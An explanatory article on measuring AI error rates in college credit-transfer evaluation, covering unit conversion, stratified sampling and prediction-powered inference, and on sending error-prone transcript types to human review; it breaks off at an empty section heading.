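# Sending error-prone cases to human review: routing AI decisions by type of input, with credit transfer as the example

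## Transcript evaluation by AI and the idea of splitting the work

An organisation that uses an AI system to decide cases has to choose which cases the system decides alone and which a person decides first. The system's error rate usually varies by type of input. It may make almost no mistakes on one kind of document and get another kind wrong one time in five. An organisation that has measured these error rates can send the error-prone kinds to its staff by default and let the system decide the rest.

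Credit transfer illustrates this division of work. When a student changes colleges, the new college decides how much of their earlier study counts towards its own degree. Colleges make many of these decisions, using records in widely varying formats, and a wrong decision can make a student repeat a course or put them in one they are not ready for. *Colleges Prepare for Credit Transfer Regulations* (Blake, 2026) cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency, that transfer students lose 43 per cent of their credits on average. This figure shows how much is at stake, but it does not measure how often evaluators err, because much of the loss may be correct under the receiving colleges' rules. From July 2027, US accreditors must ensure that colleges explain every denied credit in writing, decide before the student makes a nonrefundable financial commitment,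 and offer an appeal.

### From transcript to degree

A transcript is a college's official record of a student's courses, credits and grades. Evaluating it takes four steps: reading the document, converting its credits and grades, matching its courses to those at the receiving college, and applying the result to a degree.

Software reads a transcript most easily when it arrives as structured data, with a labelled field for each course, grade and credit value. With a scan, the software must first recognise the characters and then work out which number is the credit value and which the grade. Georgia Tech's *Transfer Credit* page asks for official transcripts only, preferably electronic. *Transferring to UGA streamlined with new tech* reports that the University of Georgia receives about 25,000 transcripts a year, with hundreds of thousands of courses to translate.

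Conversion puts the credits and grades into the receiving college's own units. Colleges do this differently even when they agree on the ratio. Washington State University's *Transfer Credit Report Key* (2021) gives a multiplier of 0.67 for quarter credits, so a four-credit course becomes 2.68 semester credits. Gallaudet University publishes a rounded table in which the same course becomes 3. Ten such courses come to 26.8 credits at Washington State and, if Gallaudet applies its table course by course, 30 there. Both totals are correct under the local rules, so a model has to apply the rule of the college that uses it. Kenyon College uses its own unit, equal to 8 semester hours or 12 quarter hours.

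The third step, matching, takes the most academic judgement. An evaluator looks for a local course that covers the same material, usually starting from an articulation table, a list of equivalents the college has already approved. If the course is not in the table, someone has to compare descriptions or syllabuses. In California alone, matching community college courses to those of four-year institutions could involve more than 36 million pairs, according to Walden's account of a session at the annual meeting of the American Association of Collegiate Registrars and Admissions Officers (AACRAO). Software can propose matches at that scale. One tool, CourseWise, reads transcripts and recommends equivalents even from incomplete data. NASH's *Transforming Transfer Pathways Through Artificial Intelligence* describes a pilot of it planned for more than 120 campuses.

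A course can transfer without helping the student graduate. For example, a statistics course may transfer as a general elective but not meet the statistics requirement of a psychology major. The last step, applying credit to a degree, therefore depends on programme rules and on limits such as Washington State's ceiling of 73 lower-division transfer hours towards graduation. Ithaka S+R's *Scaling Transfer Transparency*, a study of colleges that put their transfer rules on a public website, found that outdated equivalencies and unwritten, informal exceptions limited what the site could show. A model that works from the same records would be limited by the same problems.

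Mistakes made early in this sequence affect later steps. A mistake about the credit system, for example, changes the value of every course on the page, while a misread course title affects only one course.

### Semesters, quarters and trimesters

Most problems with credit values come from the academic calendar. A semester college divides the main academic year into two terms and a quarter college into three, with summer as the fourth quarter. A bachelor's degree normally takes 8 semesters or 12 quarters, according to NCES, the US federal agency for education statistics.

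The usual conversion between quarter and semester credits follows from the length of the terms. Boise State University's *Common Data Set Definitions*, a glossary that many American colleges share for reporting, defines a credit hour as a 50-minute hour of instruction over 15 weeks in a semester system or 10 weeks in a quarter system. A quarter credit therefore represents two-thirds as much teaching as a semester credit, and 45 quarter credits equal 30 semester credits. Georgia Tech's *Transfer Pathway Frequently Asked Questions* uses these two totals as its entry requirement. A system that mistakes 45 quarter credits for semester credits gives the student 50% more credit than they earned. If it mistakes 30 semester credits for quarter credits, it converts them to 20.

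European universities generally use the European Credit Transfer and Accumulation System (ECTS), in which a full-time year is 60 credits. American evaluators usually convert 60 ECTS credits to about 30 semester credits, because a full-time American year is roughly 30. Gallaudet, one exception, gives no fixed ratio for international credit and refers students to a specialist.

An ordinary student-records system can do all of this arithmetic without AI. Oracle's *Converting Transfer Credit Units* describes one that looks up a multiplier in a table and converts a three-unit semester class to 4.5 quarter units. The hard part is knowing which multiplier applies, and the word "trimester" is the clearest example.

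In US federal usage, a trimester credit equals a semester credit. Federal Student Aid, the office that runs the government's student grants and loans, sets the minimum academic year at 24 semester or trimester hours, or 36 quarter hours. Its rules on standard terms also group semesters and trimesters together, at 14 to 21 weeks, compared with 9 to 13 for quarters, according to NASFAA's *ED Dept Loosens Requirements for Academic Term Lengths*. But colleges can use the word differently. *Different Kinds Of Academic Calendars*, from the college-search site College Raptor, describes a trimester year as three terms of 10 or 11 weeks, which is the length of a quarter. College Raptor is a weaker authority than a registrar, but this use of the word is natural because a quarter college also teaches three terms between autumn and spring. At such a college, 45 "trimester" credits may be worth 30 semester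 credits, rather than the 45 they would be worth under the federal definition.

Term length does not fully settle the matter either. A college with short terms can hold longer classes and award semester-sized credits for them. STEDI's copy of the code list for X12, a standard for exchanging records electronically, gives a trimester as about 13 to 15 weeks and a quarter as about 10 to 14, so a 14-week term fits both. NCES notes that some institutions also call terms shorter than 9 weeks or longer than 21 semesters, quarters or trimesters. The same problem arises on a form for secondary-school grades, for which STARS's *How To Enter Trimester Based Grades* has separate instructions for applicants whose trimesters each equal a semester. The safest evidence is the key that many colleges print on the transcript, but a system that reads only the course list will miss it.

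A single transcript can contain both quarter and semester credits. The University of Cincinnati moved from quarters to semesters in autumn 2012, and according to its *Transcript Key*, transcripts with both kinds of coursework show a conversion calculation just before the first semester entry. A multiplier based on the university's current calendar would be wrong for everything above that calculation.

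### How far colleges use AI for this work

The best count of AI adoption comes from a small AACRAO survey of American institutions, now over a year old, which Kilgore and Boeding (2025) report in *AI-Supported Credit Mobility*. The survey drew 119 respondents, a response rate of 6 per cent. Of the 114 who answered the question about use, 17 (15 per cent) used AI somewhere in their credit-transfer work. Kilgore and Boeding caution that the sample is not statistically representative. Colleges interested in AI may also have been more likely to reply, in which case 15 per cent was too high for the country as a whole.

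Most of the 17 used AI for preparatory work, such as reading electronic transcripts, building articulation rules and getting files ready for a person. Fifteen used it for ordinary transfer credit and five for international credit. At three institutions the software recommended equivalents for a person to act on, at another three it decided with no person involved, and at two it did both. Five colleges in the sample therefore had an *automated path*, a route on which the model's decision takes effect without a person checking it first. Nine of the 11 early adopters who rated accuracy saw an improvement, but these ratings were staff opinions, not error counts.

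In response to an open survey question about their concerns, some respondents worried that an AI tool could not tell semester credits from quarter credits. Most respondents worked at institutions that had no such tool, and the survey did not measure how often this confusion happens. The error is plausible and worth testing for.

Later evidence suggests that automation is still uncommon but interest is growing. Entrepreneur's *Colleges Are Automating Admissions, but Their Most Time-Consuming Work Is Still Manual* reports a 2026 survey of 40 higher-education leaders by EDMO, a vendor of admissions software, which found that 12.5 per cent had automated transcript and credit evaluation. Blake reports that enquiries to at least one AI platform for evaluating transfer credit have jumped since the new federal rules emerged.

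Universities' announcements differ mainly in how much they leave to people. *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (Gecker, 2025) reports that Georgia Tech began rolling out a tool in autumn 2025 that reads transfer students' college transcripts, which spares staff from typing each course into a database. The university's enrolment director expected it to remove "inevitable errors" as well as delay. Higher Ed Dive reports that Syracuse University has announced that AI will conduct the first review of applicants' transcripts, putting grades on a uniform scale and drafting a short summary, while staff make every admission decision. It also reports that the University of Pennsylvania uses AI in reviewing transfer credits and has staff check the results before they affect a student's file. The University of Georgia processes transcripts twice as fast with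 its new tool and still has people review all of them.

Edith Cowan University in Australia handles about 70,000 admissions applications a year, and its office also manages requests for credit. According to iTnews, its system compares an applicant's documents with the entry requirements, makes a recommendation, and sends uncertain or complex applications to an experienced assessor. The university now hopes to go further and make some offers automatically. Its director of student administration said he was "reasonably confident" that a person need not be involved every time. He may be right, but neither Edith Cowan nor the American universities gave an error rate for any type of transcript in these announcements, so an outsider cannot tell which cases are safe to automate.

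### Dividing the cases

Checking every decision, as Georgia does, preserves human control but limits the saving in labour, while checking none exposes students to the model's errors. To check only some cases, a college needs a rule for choosing which ones people decide. That rule can draw on three signals.

One basis for sending a case to human review is the type of input. The office can often tell on arrival that a transcript comes from abroad or from a quarter-system college, or that the scan is barely legible. A second basis is the model's confidence score, an estimate of how likely its output is to be right, which is available only after the model has run. The third is the stakes, since a wrong decision about a spare elective matters less than one about a prerequisite for nursing or the last three credits before graduation. Edith Cowan's rule appears to combine type and confidence, because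 an application can go to an assessor for being complex or for being uncertain.

Routing by type is older than AI. Emory University's guidance for its students who transfer to Georgia Tech requires a course-by-course evaluation by one of two outside firms for any study at an institution outside the United States. Domestic records go straight to the admissions office. In the EDMO survey, 72.5 per cent of respondents said international transcripts were among the hardest documents to process. They were describing the difficulty for their own offices, though, and a model may be error-prone on different documents.

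A *segment* is a group of cases defined by features known before the model decides, such as transcripts from quarter-system colleges. *Default routing* sends every case in a chosen segment to the *human queue*, where a person decides before anything takes effect. A model may count quarter credits as semester credits with a high confidence score, so a rule that sends only uncertain outputs to a person would miss the mistake. Default routing avoids this problem because it does not depend on the model's output.

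No university appears to have published error rates by type of transcript, so the figures below are for an invented university that receives 12,000 transcripts a year. The *segment error rate* is the share of a segment's transcripts that the model gets wrong when judged against a trusted answer.

| Segment | Transcripts a year | Segment error rate | Transcripts decided wrongly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
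| Domestic, semester | 8,400 | 2% | 168 |
| Domestic, quarter | 1,800 | 5% | 90 |
| Trimester | 300 | 18% | 54 |
| International | 1,200 | 22% | 264 |
| Illegible or unidentified | 300 | 14% | 42 |
| All transcripts | 12,000 | 5.15% | 618 |

The overall error rate of about 5 per cent is close to the rate for quarter-system transcripts only. International transcripts make up a tenth of the volume but 43 per cent of the illustrative errors. Trimester transcripts have nine times the error rate of domestic semester transcripts, but account for less than a third as many wrong decisions because there are so few of them.

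If the example university sent its trimester, international and illegible transcripts to the human queue, staff would decide 1,800 transcripts (15 per cent of the total), which contain 360 of the model's 618 errors (58 per cent). Staff also make mistakes, so the number of errors prevented would depend on their accuracy. Adding the quarter-system transcripts would double the queue to 3,600 and include 90 more of the model's errors.

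## Defining an error and measuring how often it happens

The example university's error rates are invented, and a real university would have to measure its own. It would need a definition of an error, a trusted answer to compare each decision with, and a sample with enough transcripts of every kind. Each of these choices can change the measured rate considerably.

### Types of error

Evaluators can classify an error by the step where it arose and by its effect on the student. The table gives a hypothetical example of each combination.

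| Step | Credit wrongly refused | Credit wrongly granted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The model reads 4 credits as 1 | The model reads a withdrawn course as completed |
| Conversion | The model takes 30 semester credits for quarter credits and awards 20 | The model takes 45 quarter credits for semester credits and awards 45 |
| Matching | The model gives only elective credit for a course that has a local equivalent | The model accepts business calculus as engineering calculus |
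| Applying to a degree | The model leaves a science course out of the science requirement | The model counts an elective towards a requirement it does not meet |

The step where an error occurs matters because the remedies differ. A clearer scan may fix a misreading, a corrected multiplier fixes a conversion error, and a wrong match usually needs someone who knows the subject. Where one mistake causes others, evaluators should record the earliest. For example, if a model misses the word "quarter" in the transcript's key and gets the credit total wrong as a result, the mistake to record is the reading error. To trace errors this way, a college has to store the model's output at each step as well as its final decision. Ordinary student-records software already separates some of these steps. Workday's *Reference* page on troubleshooting describes separate rules for equivalency, grades and unit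 conversion, and a report that staff can use to investigate problems.

Staff make the same kinds of mistake. For Minnesota State Colleges and Universities' *Summary of Student Credit Transfer Testing* (2010), internal auditors checked a random sample of 281 students from about 16,000 who had moved credits between the system's own colleges. They found 28 students with credits that the new college had not accepted. In ten cases the college had not recorded parts of a shared general-education curriculum as complete, in eight it had given no equivalency for a similar course, and in six the cause was a data-entry error or was unknown. The other four involved D grades or old credits, which a college may properly refuse under its own rules. The auditors estimated that 9.4% of all these students had lost credit in one of these ways (95% confidence interval 5.9% to 12.9%), and that 20.7% had met a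 process problem, such as inconsistent conversion of quarter credits or a transcript that overstated the credits counting towards a degree. These figures are 16 years old and mix errors with policy decisions, but they come from a random sample, which is rare in this field. They suggest that a college should not assume its staff's error rate is close to zero when it judges a model.

An error's effect on the student matters as much as the step where it occurs. A student wrongly refused credit may have to repeat a course, while one wrongly granted credit may be unprepared for the next course or short of a requirement just before graduation. The same pair of courses can produce either error, depending on the direction of transfer. In *Predicting Course Transferability Using Deep Embeddings and Traditional Classifiers*, Kim, Raghuraman and colleagues point out that engineering calculus would probably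 satisfy a business calculus requirement, but business calculus would probably not satisfy an engineering one.

A single error rate does not show these differences. *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) describes how Recidiviz, a nonprofit that builds software for prison and probation agencies, grades its AI's output by consequence instead. An output is BAD if it could lead to the wrong official response, such as a case note recording drug use that the person had denied. It is PARTIAL if it contains a significant inaccuracy that causes inconvenience but does not risk a wrong response, and GOOD if it is broadly accurate. The rates of BAD and PARTIAL outputs must each stay below a limit, which tightens as the product reaches more users. Inagaki argues that a claim such as "98% error free" gives no useful information about real-world impact.

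A college could easily adapt this scheme. An error would be serious if it changed which courses the student could take next or when they could graduate, and moderate if it changed the credit total but neither of those. A mislabelled spare elective would be minor. The college should settle these definitions before anyone scores the model, because it is tempting afterwards to call an awkward error minor.

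### Counting by course or by transcript

An error rate also depends on whether the college counts courses or transcripts. Suppose a model gets 1% of courses wrong and a typical transcript lists 30 courses. If the errors occur independently, the chance that all 30 are right is 0.99^30, or about 74%. A vendor could then truthfully advertise 99% accuracy even though about 26% of students received an evaluation with at least one error.

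Errors on a transcript are often not independent, because one wrong multiplier changes every course on the page. Suppose transcripts average 30 courses and 1% of courses have errors. If every error came from a wrong multiplier, 1% of transcripts would be affected, and every course on them would be wrong. If no transcript had more than one error, 30% of transcripts would be affected. A college therefore cannot convert the rate per course into a rate per transcript without knowing how the errors cluster, and it should measure both.

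For routing, the transcript is usually the better unit for measuring errors, because the whole transcript goes either to the automated path or to the human queue. In the example university's figures, a transcript counts as wrong if the model's evaluation still contains a serious or moderate error, but not if it contains only minor ones.

Tests of course-matching software often use another unit, the pair of courses. Kim and colleagues trained classifiers to tell whether two course descriptions were equivalent, and their preferred method achieved F1 scores of 0.971 to 0.996 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines the share of proposed matches that are right with the share of true matches that the software finds. The test covered courses equivalent to only five computer science requirements at San Francisco State University. It used 5,660 equivalent pairs and the same number of non-equivalent pairs,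 whereas in a real catalogue nearly all pairs are non-equivalent.

The share of equivalent pairs in a test set strongly affects how many of a classifier's proposed matches are correct. A hypothetical classifier is right on 98% of equivalent pairs and 98% of other pairs. If half the test pairs are equivalent, 98% of the matches it proposes are correct. If only 100 of 10,000 pairs are equivalent, it finds 98 of them but also proposes 198 false matches, so two-thirds of its proposals are wrong. Kim and colleagues describe their dataset as limited and plan to test more campuses and disciplines. Until someone tests their method on a realistic mix of pairs, its score can't be used to estimate how many students would receive a wrong match.

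### Building reference answers

To score a model, a college needs a *reference answer* for each case, which is the decision it will treat as correct, reached by a stated procedure. Reading and conversion usually have one right answer under local rules, but matching often doesn't because colleges set different standards. The University of Minnesota's *Evaluator FAQs, Transfer Evaluation System (TES)* (2024) gives a 75% match in content as the typical baseline for a direct equivalency. Marquette University's *Transfer Course/Credit Evaluation Procedures* sets the threshold at two-thirds. A course with a 70% overlap would pass at Marquette and normally fail at Minnesota, so a reference answer from one university could be an error at the other.

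The written standard should also specify who may apply it. Maryland requires faculty who are experts in the subject to determine equivalencies and forbids non-academic staff from doing so. It also forbids institutions from considering course numbers or levels when they compare content. A Maryland college would need faculty to set the reference answers for matching, though registry staff could presumably set those for reading transcripts and choosing multipliers.

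In a sound procedure, two evaluators work without seeing each other's answers or the model's, because a person who has read a plausible suggestion may just accept it. When they disagree, a third evaluator, the adjudicator, decides and records the reason. The college then reports, for each segment, how often the first two agreed before adjudication.

Raw agreement can overstate how consistent evaluators are. If two evaluators each accept 90% of courses, they would agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 for joint acceptances plus 0.1 × 0.1 for joint refusals). Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. With 91% observed agreement, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, which means the evaluators achieved only half of the possible improvement over chance.

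Low agreement among evaluators can mean that the written rule is vague or that the cases are debatable. The Colorado Office of the State Auditor's *Higher Education Transfer Credits* (2025) describes a student whose 12 credits from a foreign university, for courses in economics, business and public speaking, were accepted by the Community College of Aurora. When the student transferred to the University of Colorado Denver, staff there reviewed the foreign transcript and refused all 12 credits, concluding that the courses were not academic. A model's answer would have matched one college's decision and contradicted the other's. If evaluators at a single college often split like this on international transcripts, part of the model's apparent error rate on those transcripts reflects disagreement among people. The college can clarify its rule or accept more than one reference answer for such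 cases.

Mistakes in the reference answers distort the measured error rate most where the model is rarely wrong. Suppose the model is wrong on 2% of domestic semester transcripts and the reference answers are independently wrong on another 2%. The model and the reference would differ on about 4% of transcripts, and the college would measure twice the true error rate. The same 2% of mistakes would barely affect the estimate for a segment where the model is wrong 20% of the time. It is therefore worth having the adjudicator recheck every case in which the model contradicts two evaluators who agree, and a random sample of cases in which all three agree.

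Past decisions are an imperfect substitute, even though a college already has thousands of them, because they go out of date and contain errors that nobody has noticed. At Penn State, where each discipline decides how long its equivalency decisions remain good, a staff member noted that a 20-year-old review does not show that a course is still the same. Another university learned that it had overlooked a three-credit English course during an evaluation only when staff at the Colorado Office of the State Auditor found the mistake.

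Some past decisions are consistent and still wrong. The same audit found that three two-year colleges had refused a total of 47 credits to four students because the students' programmes did not require the courses. State policy guaranteed that those credits would transfer regardless. Two of the colleges have since changed their practice. A model that repeated these refusals would show no errors when tested against the old records, even though each refusal would break the current rule.

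### What the SUNY study measured

The largest published test of AI for matching courses used past decisions as its standard, and it shows both the value and the limits of doing so. For *Advancing credit mobility through stakeholder-informed AI design and adoption*, Kwak, Adelkar and Pardos (2026) worked with the State University of New York (SUNY), a system of 64 institutions. Their data covered 120,749 transferable courses at 52 of those institutions and 156,968 articulation pairs, which are pairs of courses that SUNY formally treats as equivalent.

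The method turns each course's title and description into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that courses with similar text have similar vectors. Text alone can be misleading, as at one campus where 11 internship courses from different departments had similar vectors, probably because every title contained "Internship" and the descriptions gave only abbreviated department codes. Kwak and colleagues therefore used existing agreements to learn an adjustment for each college. For a course with vector x at college i, the predicted vector at college j is x·Mᵢ·Mⱼᵀ, where Mᵢ and Mⱼ are matrices learned for the two colleges and ᵀ means the transpose. Training brings this prediction close to the vector of the course that college j accepts. The system then ranks the nearest courses at college j as candidates. The best version also used records of which courses students had taken.

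Kwak and colleagues trained the system on four-fifths of the agreements and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this five times so that every agreement was tested once. The best model ranked the agreed equivalent first for 76% of courses, compared with only 14% for the best earlier method. It placed the agreed equivalent in the top five for 93% of courses, so a list of five would save an evaluator a great deal of searching.

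The model's error rate could differ from 24% if it decided alone. The test included only courses with a known equivalent, so it could not measure how often the model proposes a match for a course that has none, the error that wrongly grants credit. Some of the apparent misses may also have been acceptable matches that no college had yet approved.

A missing agreement does not prove that two courses differ, because it may only mean that nobody has compared them. Kwak and colleagues needed examples of non-equivalent courses to set a similarity threshold, so they used random pairs without an agreement, which they call pseudo-negatives. The model found about 2.8 million new candidate pairs above the threshold, nearly 18 times the number of existing agreements. It would be wrong to count all of these as errors or all as discoveries, because only a person who compares the courses can tell which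 they are.

The study measured human acceptance using an earlier, weaker model, which ranked the agreed course first 41% of the time and in the top five 71%. Forty-one articulation staff and 19 faculty members each judged a series of cases, either choosing a suitable match from seven recommended courses or saying there was none. Staff chose a match in 63% of cases and faculty in 59%, for an average of 61%. Several participants complained that the model relied on shared words, as when it matched "Topics in Algebra" with "Elements of Algebra".

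Kwak and colleagues applied this 61% adoption rate to the new candidates and projected about 1.7 million additional equivalencies. They regard the projection as conservative because the later model is more accurate. But it may be too high, because participants could choose any of seven courses, whereas the projection applies their rate to the single best candidate for each course. The decisions were also hypothetical, and Kwak and colleagues acknowledge that people may be stricter when real students are affected. The adoption rate also doesn't measure how many recommendations are correct, since people can accept a wrong one.

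They suggest that faculty could eventually audit a sample of the model's equivalencies instead of approving every pair. Such an audit would also provide expert judgements on pairs with no existing agreement, which the study lacks.

### Drawing the sample

A college can estimate the error rate from a sample only if it knows how each case got into the sample. In a *probability sample*, every case has a known chance of selection above zero. A *random audit* checks a probability sample of decisions, including those that nobody has questioned.

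Another part of the Colorado audit shows how a carefully chosen sample can fail this test. To examine one type of transfer agreement, the auditors selected 51 of 353 students. They took all 32 students with particular warning signs, such as not receiving third-year status on arrival, and 19 at random from the 89 who had third-year status but had not yet graduated. Colleges had failed to accept some credits or grant the right status for 13 of the 51, or 25%. This was a sensible way to find problems, but the 232 students outside these two groups had no chance of selection, so the 25% does not estimate the problem rate among all 353.

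The simplest probability sample gives every transcript the same chance of selection. If the example university drew 1,000 of its 12,000 transcripts in proportion to its segments, it would get 700 domestic semester transcripts, 150 domestic quarter, 100 international, 25 trimester and 25 illegible or unidentified. Suppose the model was wrong on 5 of the 25 trimester transcripts. The estimated error rate would be 20%, but the 95% Wilson interval would run from 9% to 39%. The segment might be a reasonable candidate for automation with some extra checks if the true rate were near 9%, but not if it were near 39%.

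The Wilson interval contains every true error rate that is reasonably compatible with the observed count. With an observed share p, a sample of n cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The Wilson interval is more reliable in small samples than the simpler textbook interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n). If the model made no errors on the 25 transcripts, the textbook interval would run from 0% to 0%, implying certainty that the model never makes errors, while the Wilson interval would run from 0% to 13%.

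To learn more about small segments, the university can *stratify*, which means deciding in advance how many transcripts to draw at random from each segment. If it draws 200 from each, it still checks 1,000 in total. If 36 of the 200 trimester transcripts were wrong, the estimate would be 18% and the interval 13% to 24%. That interval treats the 200 as a sample from a very large set of similar transcripts, which is appropriate for predicting next year's errors. The interval for just this year's 300 trimester transcripts would be narrower, roughly 15% to 21%, because the university has checked two-thirds of them.

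Equal samples make the error estimate for the domestic semester segment less precise. The number of checked transcripts in that segment falls from 700 to 200, and at an illustrative error rate of 2%, the interval widens from about 1.2–3.3% to 0.8–5.0%. On 8,400 transcripts a year, the upper ends correspond to about 280 and 420 wrong decisions. This is the segment the university most wants to automate, so it might prefer a compromise, such as checking 400 domestic semester transcripts and 150 from each of the other four segments.

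After stratifying, the university must reweight its results before it quotes an overall rate. With 200 transcripts per segment and the illustrative error rates, evaluators would find about 122 errors in 1,000 transcripts, or 12.2%. This figure is far too high, because trimester and illegible transcripts make up 40% of the sample and only 5% of the intake. Multiplying each segment's error rate by its share of the intake gives the right answer:

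(0.70 × 2%) + (0.15 × 5%) + (0.025 × 18%) + (0.10 × 22%) + (0.025 × 14%) = 5.15%

In a review of guaranteed general-education courses, Colorado auditors drew 20 students at random from each of three groups, which contained 170, 734 and 965 students. Receiving colleges had mishandled credits for 4 of the 60, all in the smallest group. The audit reports this as 7% of the students reviewed, but weighting the results by group size gives an estimate of only about 1.8% for the whole population. That estimate is rough, because finding no problems among the 20 students sampled from each larger group is compatible with a true rate of up to 16% in that group.

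### Combining human labels with machine grades

Reference answers are expensive. If two evaluators each judge 1,000 transcripts of 30 courses, they make 60,000 course decisions in total before anyone resolves their disagreements. A college may therefore want a second AI system to grade the first system's decisions. Machine grades cost very little. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) had a small language model grade 68,371 chatbot responses for about six dollars.

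Machine grades on their own give a biased error rate. The share of decisions that a grader marks correct depends on its own mistakes as well as the model's, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains. If a grader passes 95% of correct decisions and catches 60% of wrong ones, and the model's true error rate is the illustrative 5.15%, the grader will mark about 7.8% of decisions as wrong. Just over 3 percentage points of that are real errors, and nearly 5 are false alarms. More machine grades would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

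A small human-labelled sample has the opposite weakness, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) points out: it avoids the grader's bias but gives a noisy estimate. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the two. For a simple random sample within one segment, the estimate is:

error rate = (machine-graded error rate over all cases) + (human error rate − machine-graded error rate, both over the labelled cases)

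The second bracket measures how far the machine grades are off, using cases where the human answer is available, and adds the difference back.

Suppose that a machine grader marks 12% of the example university's 300 trimester transcripts as wrong. People check 100 of the 300 at random and find 18 wrong, while the machine grader marked 11 of those 100 as wrong. The estimated error rate is 12% + (18% − 11%), or 19%. If 9 of the grader's 11 flags were right, the variance of this estimate is about 29% lower than with the human labels alone. The estimate is then about as precise as one from 140 human labels without the machine grader. This saving is useful, but human evaluators are still needed.

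The saving depends on how well the machine grades track the human ones. Kawano and colleagues tested the method by estimating a model's accuracy on 34 types of benchmark task, with about 27 labelled questions per type, close to the 25 trimester transcripts in the proportional sample above. With the labels alone, the typical (root-mean-square) error was 8.2 percentage points. Adding predictions from a single older model's answers to the same questions raised it to about 10.6 points. A better predictor, the share of many earlier models that had answered each question correctly, gave an error of 7.4 points.

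A refinement known as PPI++ prevents most of the harm from weak predictions. It multiplies the machine-based adjustment by a number calculated from the data, which is close to 1 when the predictions are good and close to 0 when they are useless. With the same weak predictors, the typical error fell back to between 0.080 and 0.082, about the same as with no predictions, so a college should use this tuned version. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, argues that the basic formula is algebraically the same as one that survey statisticians published in 1976, and that the tuned version corresponds to their generalised regression estimator. Colleges can therefore draw on decades of survey practice when they plan how many labels to collect.

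The correction is not safe to reuse on a different model. Fiedler used the same machine graders on two language models' answers to biology questions and measured how well each grader separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. One grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. In one subject, applying a correction calibrated on a single model to both led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. A college that changes its transcript model should collect new human labels and check the grader separately in each segment, because a grader that works well on domestic transcripts may miss errors on foreign ones.

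Checking every segment leaves few labels for each one. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) uses labels from related groups to improve the machine predictions, while still correcting each group with its own labels. Other methods go further and pull a small segment's estimate towards those of similar segments.

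### Complaints and other skewed labels

Many colleges learn of errors mainly when someone objects. At the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, for instance, *A transfer course or AP score is wrong on Degree Audit* tells advisers to submit a ticket if they or their students believe a course transferred incorrectly. These tickets are a good way to correct individual records but a poor basis for an error rate.

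Most people affected by an error may never complain. Minnesota State Colleges and Universities' *Summary of Student Credit Transfer Findings and Integration of Recommendations* (2010) reports a survey in which two-thirds of the students whose credits had not transferred as expected did not know they could appeal. Of those who appealed, 89% had some or all of the credits accepted. That figure can't be used to estimate the error rate among all refusals, because students with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal. Colorado's education department receives between zero and two complaints about transfer credit a year. Auditors found transfer problems for 23 of the 176 students they selected, although they had selected partly from places where problems were likely.

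Complaints also miss almost all errors that give a student too much credit, because the student has little reason to object and may not know that anything is wrong. An error rate based on complaints would therefore make a model that tends to grant too much credit look better than one that tends to grant too little, even if both made the same number of mistakes.

Collecting more complaints does not remove the bias in an error rate estimated from them. Suppose that 18% of trimester transcripts are wrong and that a wrong one is twice as likely as a correct one to reach a reviewer. Reviewers will then find errors in about 31% of the transcripts they check, whether they check 50 or 5,000.

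Kawano and colleagues demonstrated this with PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations in which users rated every response from 1 to 100 and chose the ones they preferred. Chosen responses averaged 81.7 and rejected ones 54.1. The researchers drew samples in which a chosen response was only 0.54 times as likely to appear as a rejected one, then calculated average satisfaction as if they had sampled evenly. They repeated this 100 times at each sample size. As the samples grew, the estimates stayed biased and the 95% confidence intervals narrowed around the wrong value, so they contained the true average far less than 95% of the time.

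Prediction-powered inference did not remove the bias. Its correction assumes that the machine grader's average error is the same in the labelled cases as in all the others. In this dataset, the machine's scores for chosen and rejected responses differed by only about 5 points, while the users' ratings differed by about 28. The machine grades therefore reflected little of the difference that had skewed the sample.

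If a college knows each case's chance of selection, it can correct for a deliberate skew by weighting each case by one divided by that chance, as reweighting by segment does. Nobody knows the chance that a given student will complain, and Kawano and colleagues note that nobody can tell from the labelled cases alone whether a guess at it is right. The same problem arises when staff check transcripts because they look odd. It can also arise when staff use earlier results to pick the next cases, because most work on prediction-powered inference assumes a sampling scheme fixed in advance, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

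A college can still use complaints to discover types of error it had not thought to look for, and then use a random audit to measure how common they are. Recidiviz uses both kinds of checking after a product's full release. Its reviewers read every output that the automated grader marks BAD or PARTIAL, and a sample of those it marks GOOD, because errors the grader misses can only be found there.

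## Finding the kinds of transcript where errors concentrate

A college has to list its segments before it can draw a stratified sample. Staff can write the first list from what they know about transcripts. The college can then search its scored cases for error-prone groups that nobody thought to list. A long search will also turn up groups that look bad only by chance, so the college has to test any group it finds before acting on it.

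### Candidates from knowledge of the process

The steps of an evaluation suggest which features to check.

| Feature | Why errors may concentrate there | How the office can know it at intake |
|---|---|---|
| Academic calendar | The model may apply the wrong multiplier | A directory of institutions, or the transcript's key |
| Country | Credit systems and course structures differ | The institution's address |
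| Language | Course titles need translating before matching | The country, or language-detection software |
| Grading scale | The lowest number is the best grade in some systems and the worst in others | The country and institution |
| File type | The model has to recognise the characters on a scan | The file itself |
| Institution new to the college | The articulation table has no entries for it | The college's own records |

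The list leaves out features known only after the model has run, such as the number of unmatched courses, because they cannot define a segment.

Corrections that staff make to records during an evaluation can distort a later analysis. Suppose a transcript arrives marked "semester" and an evaluator changes this to "trimester". The analysis will count it in the trimester segment, although the office would have routed it as a semester transcript. The college should therefore save the value each feature had on arrival and use that value in its analysis.

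### Searching combinations of features

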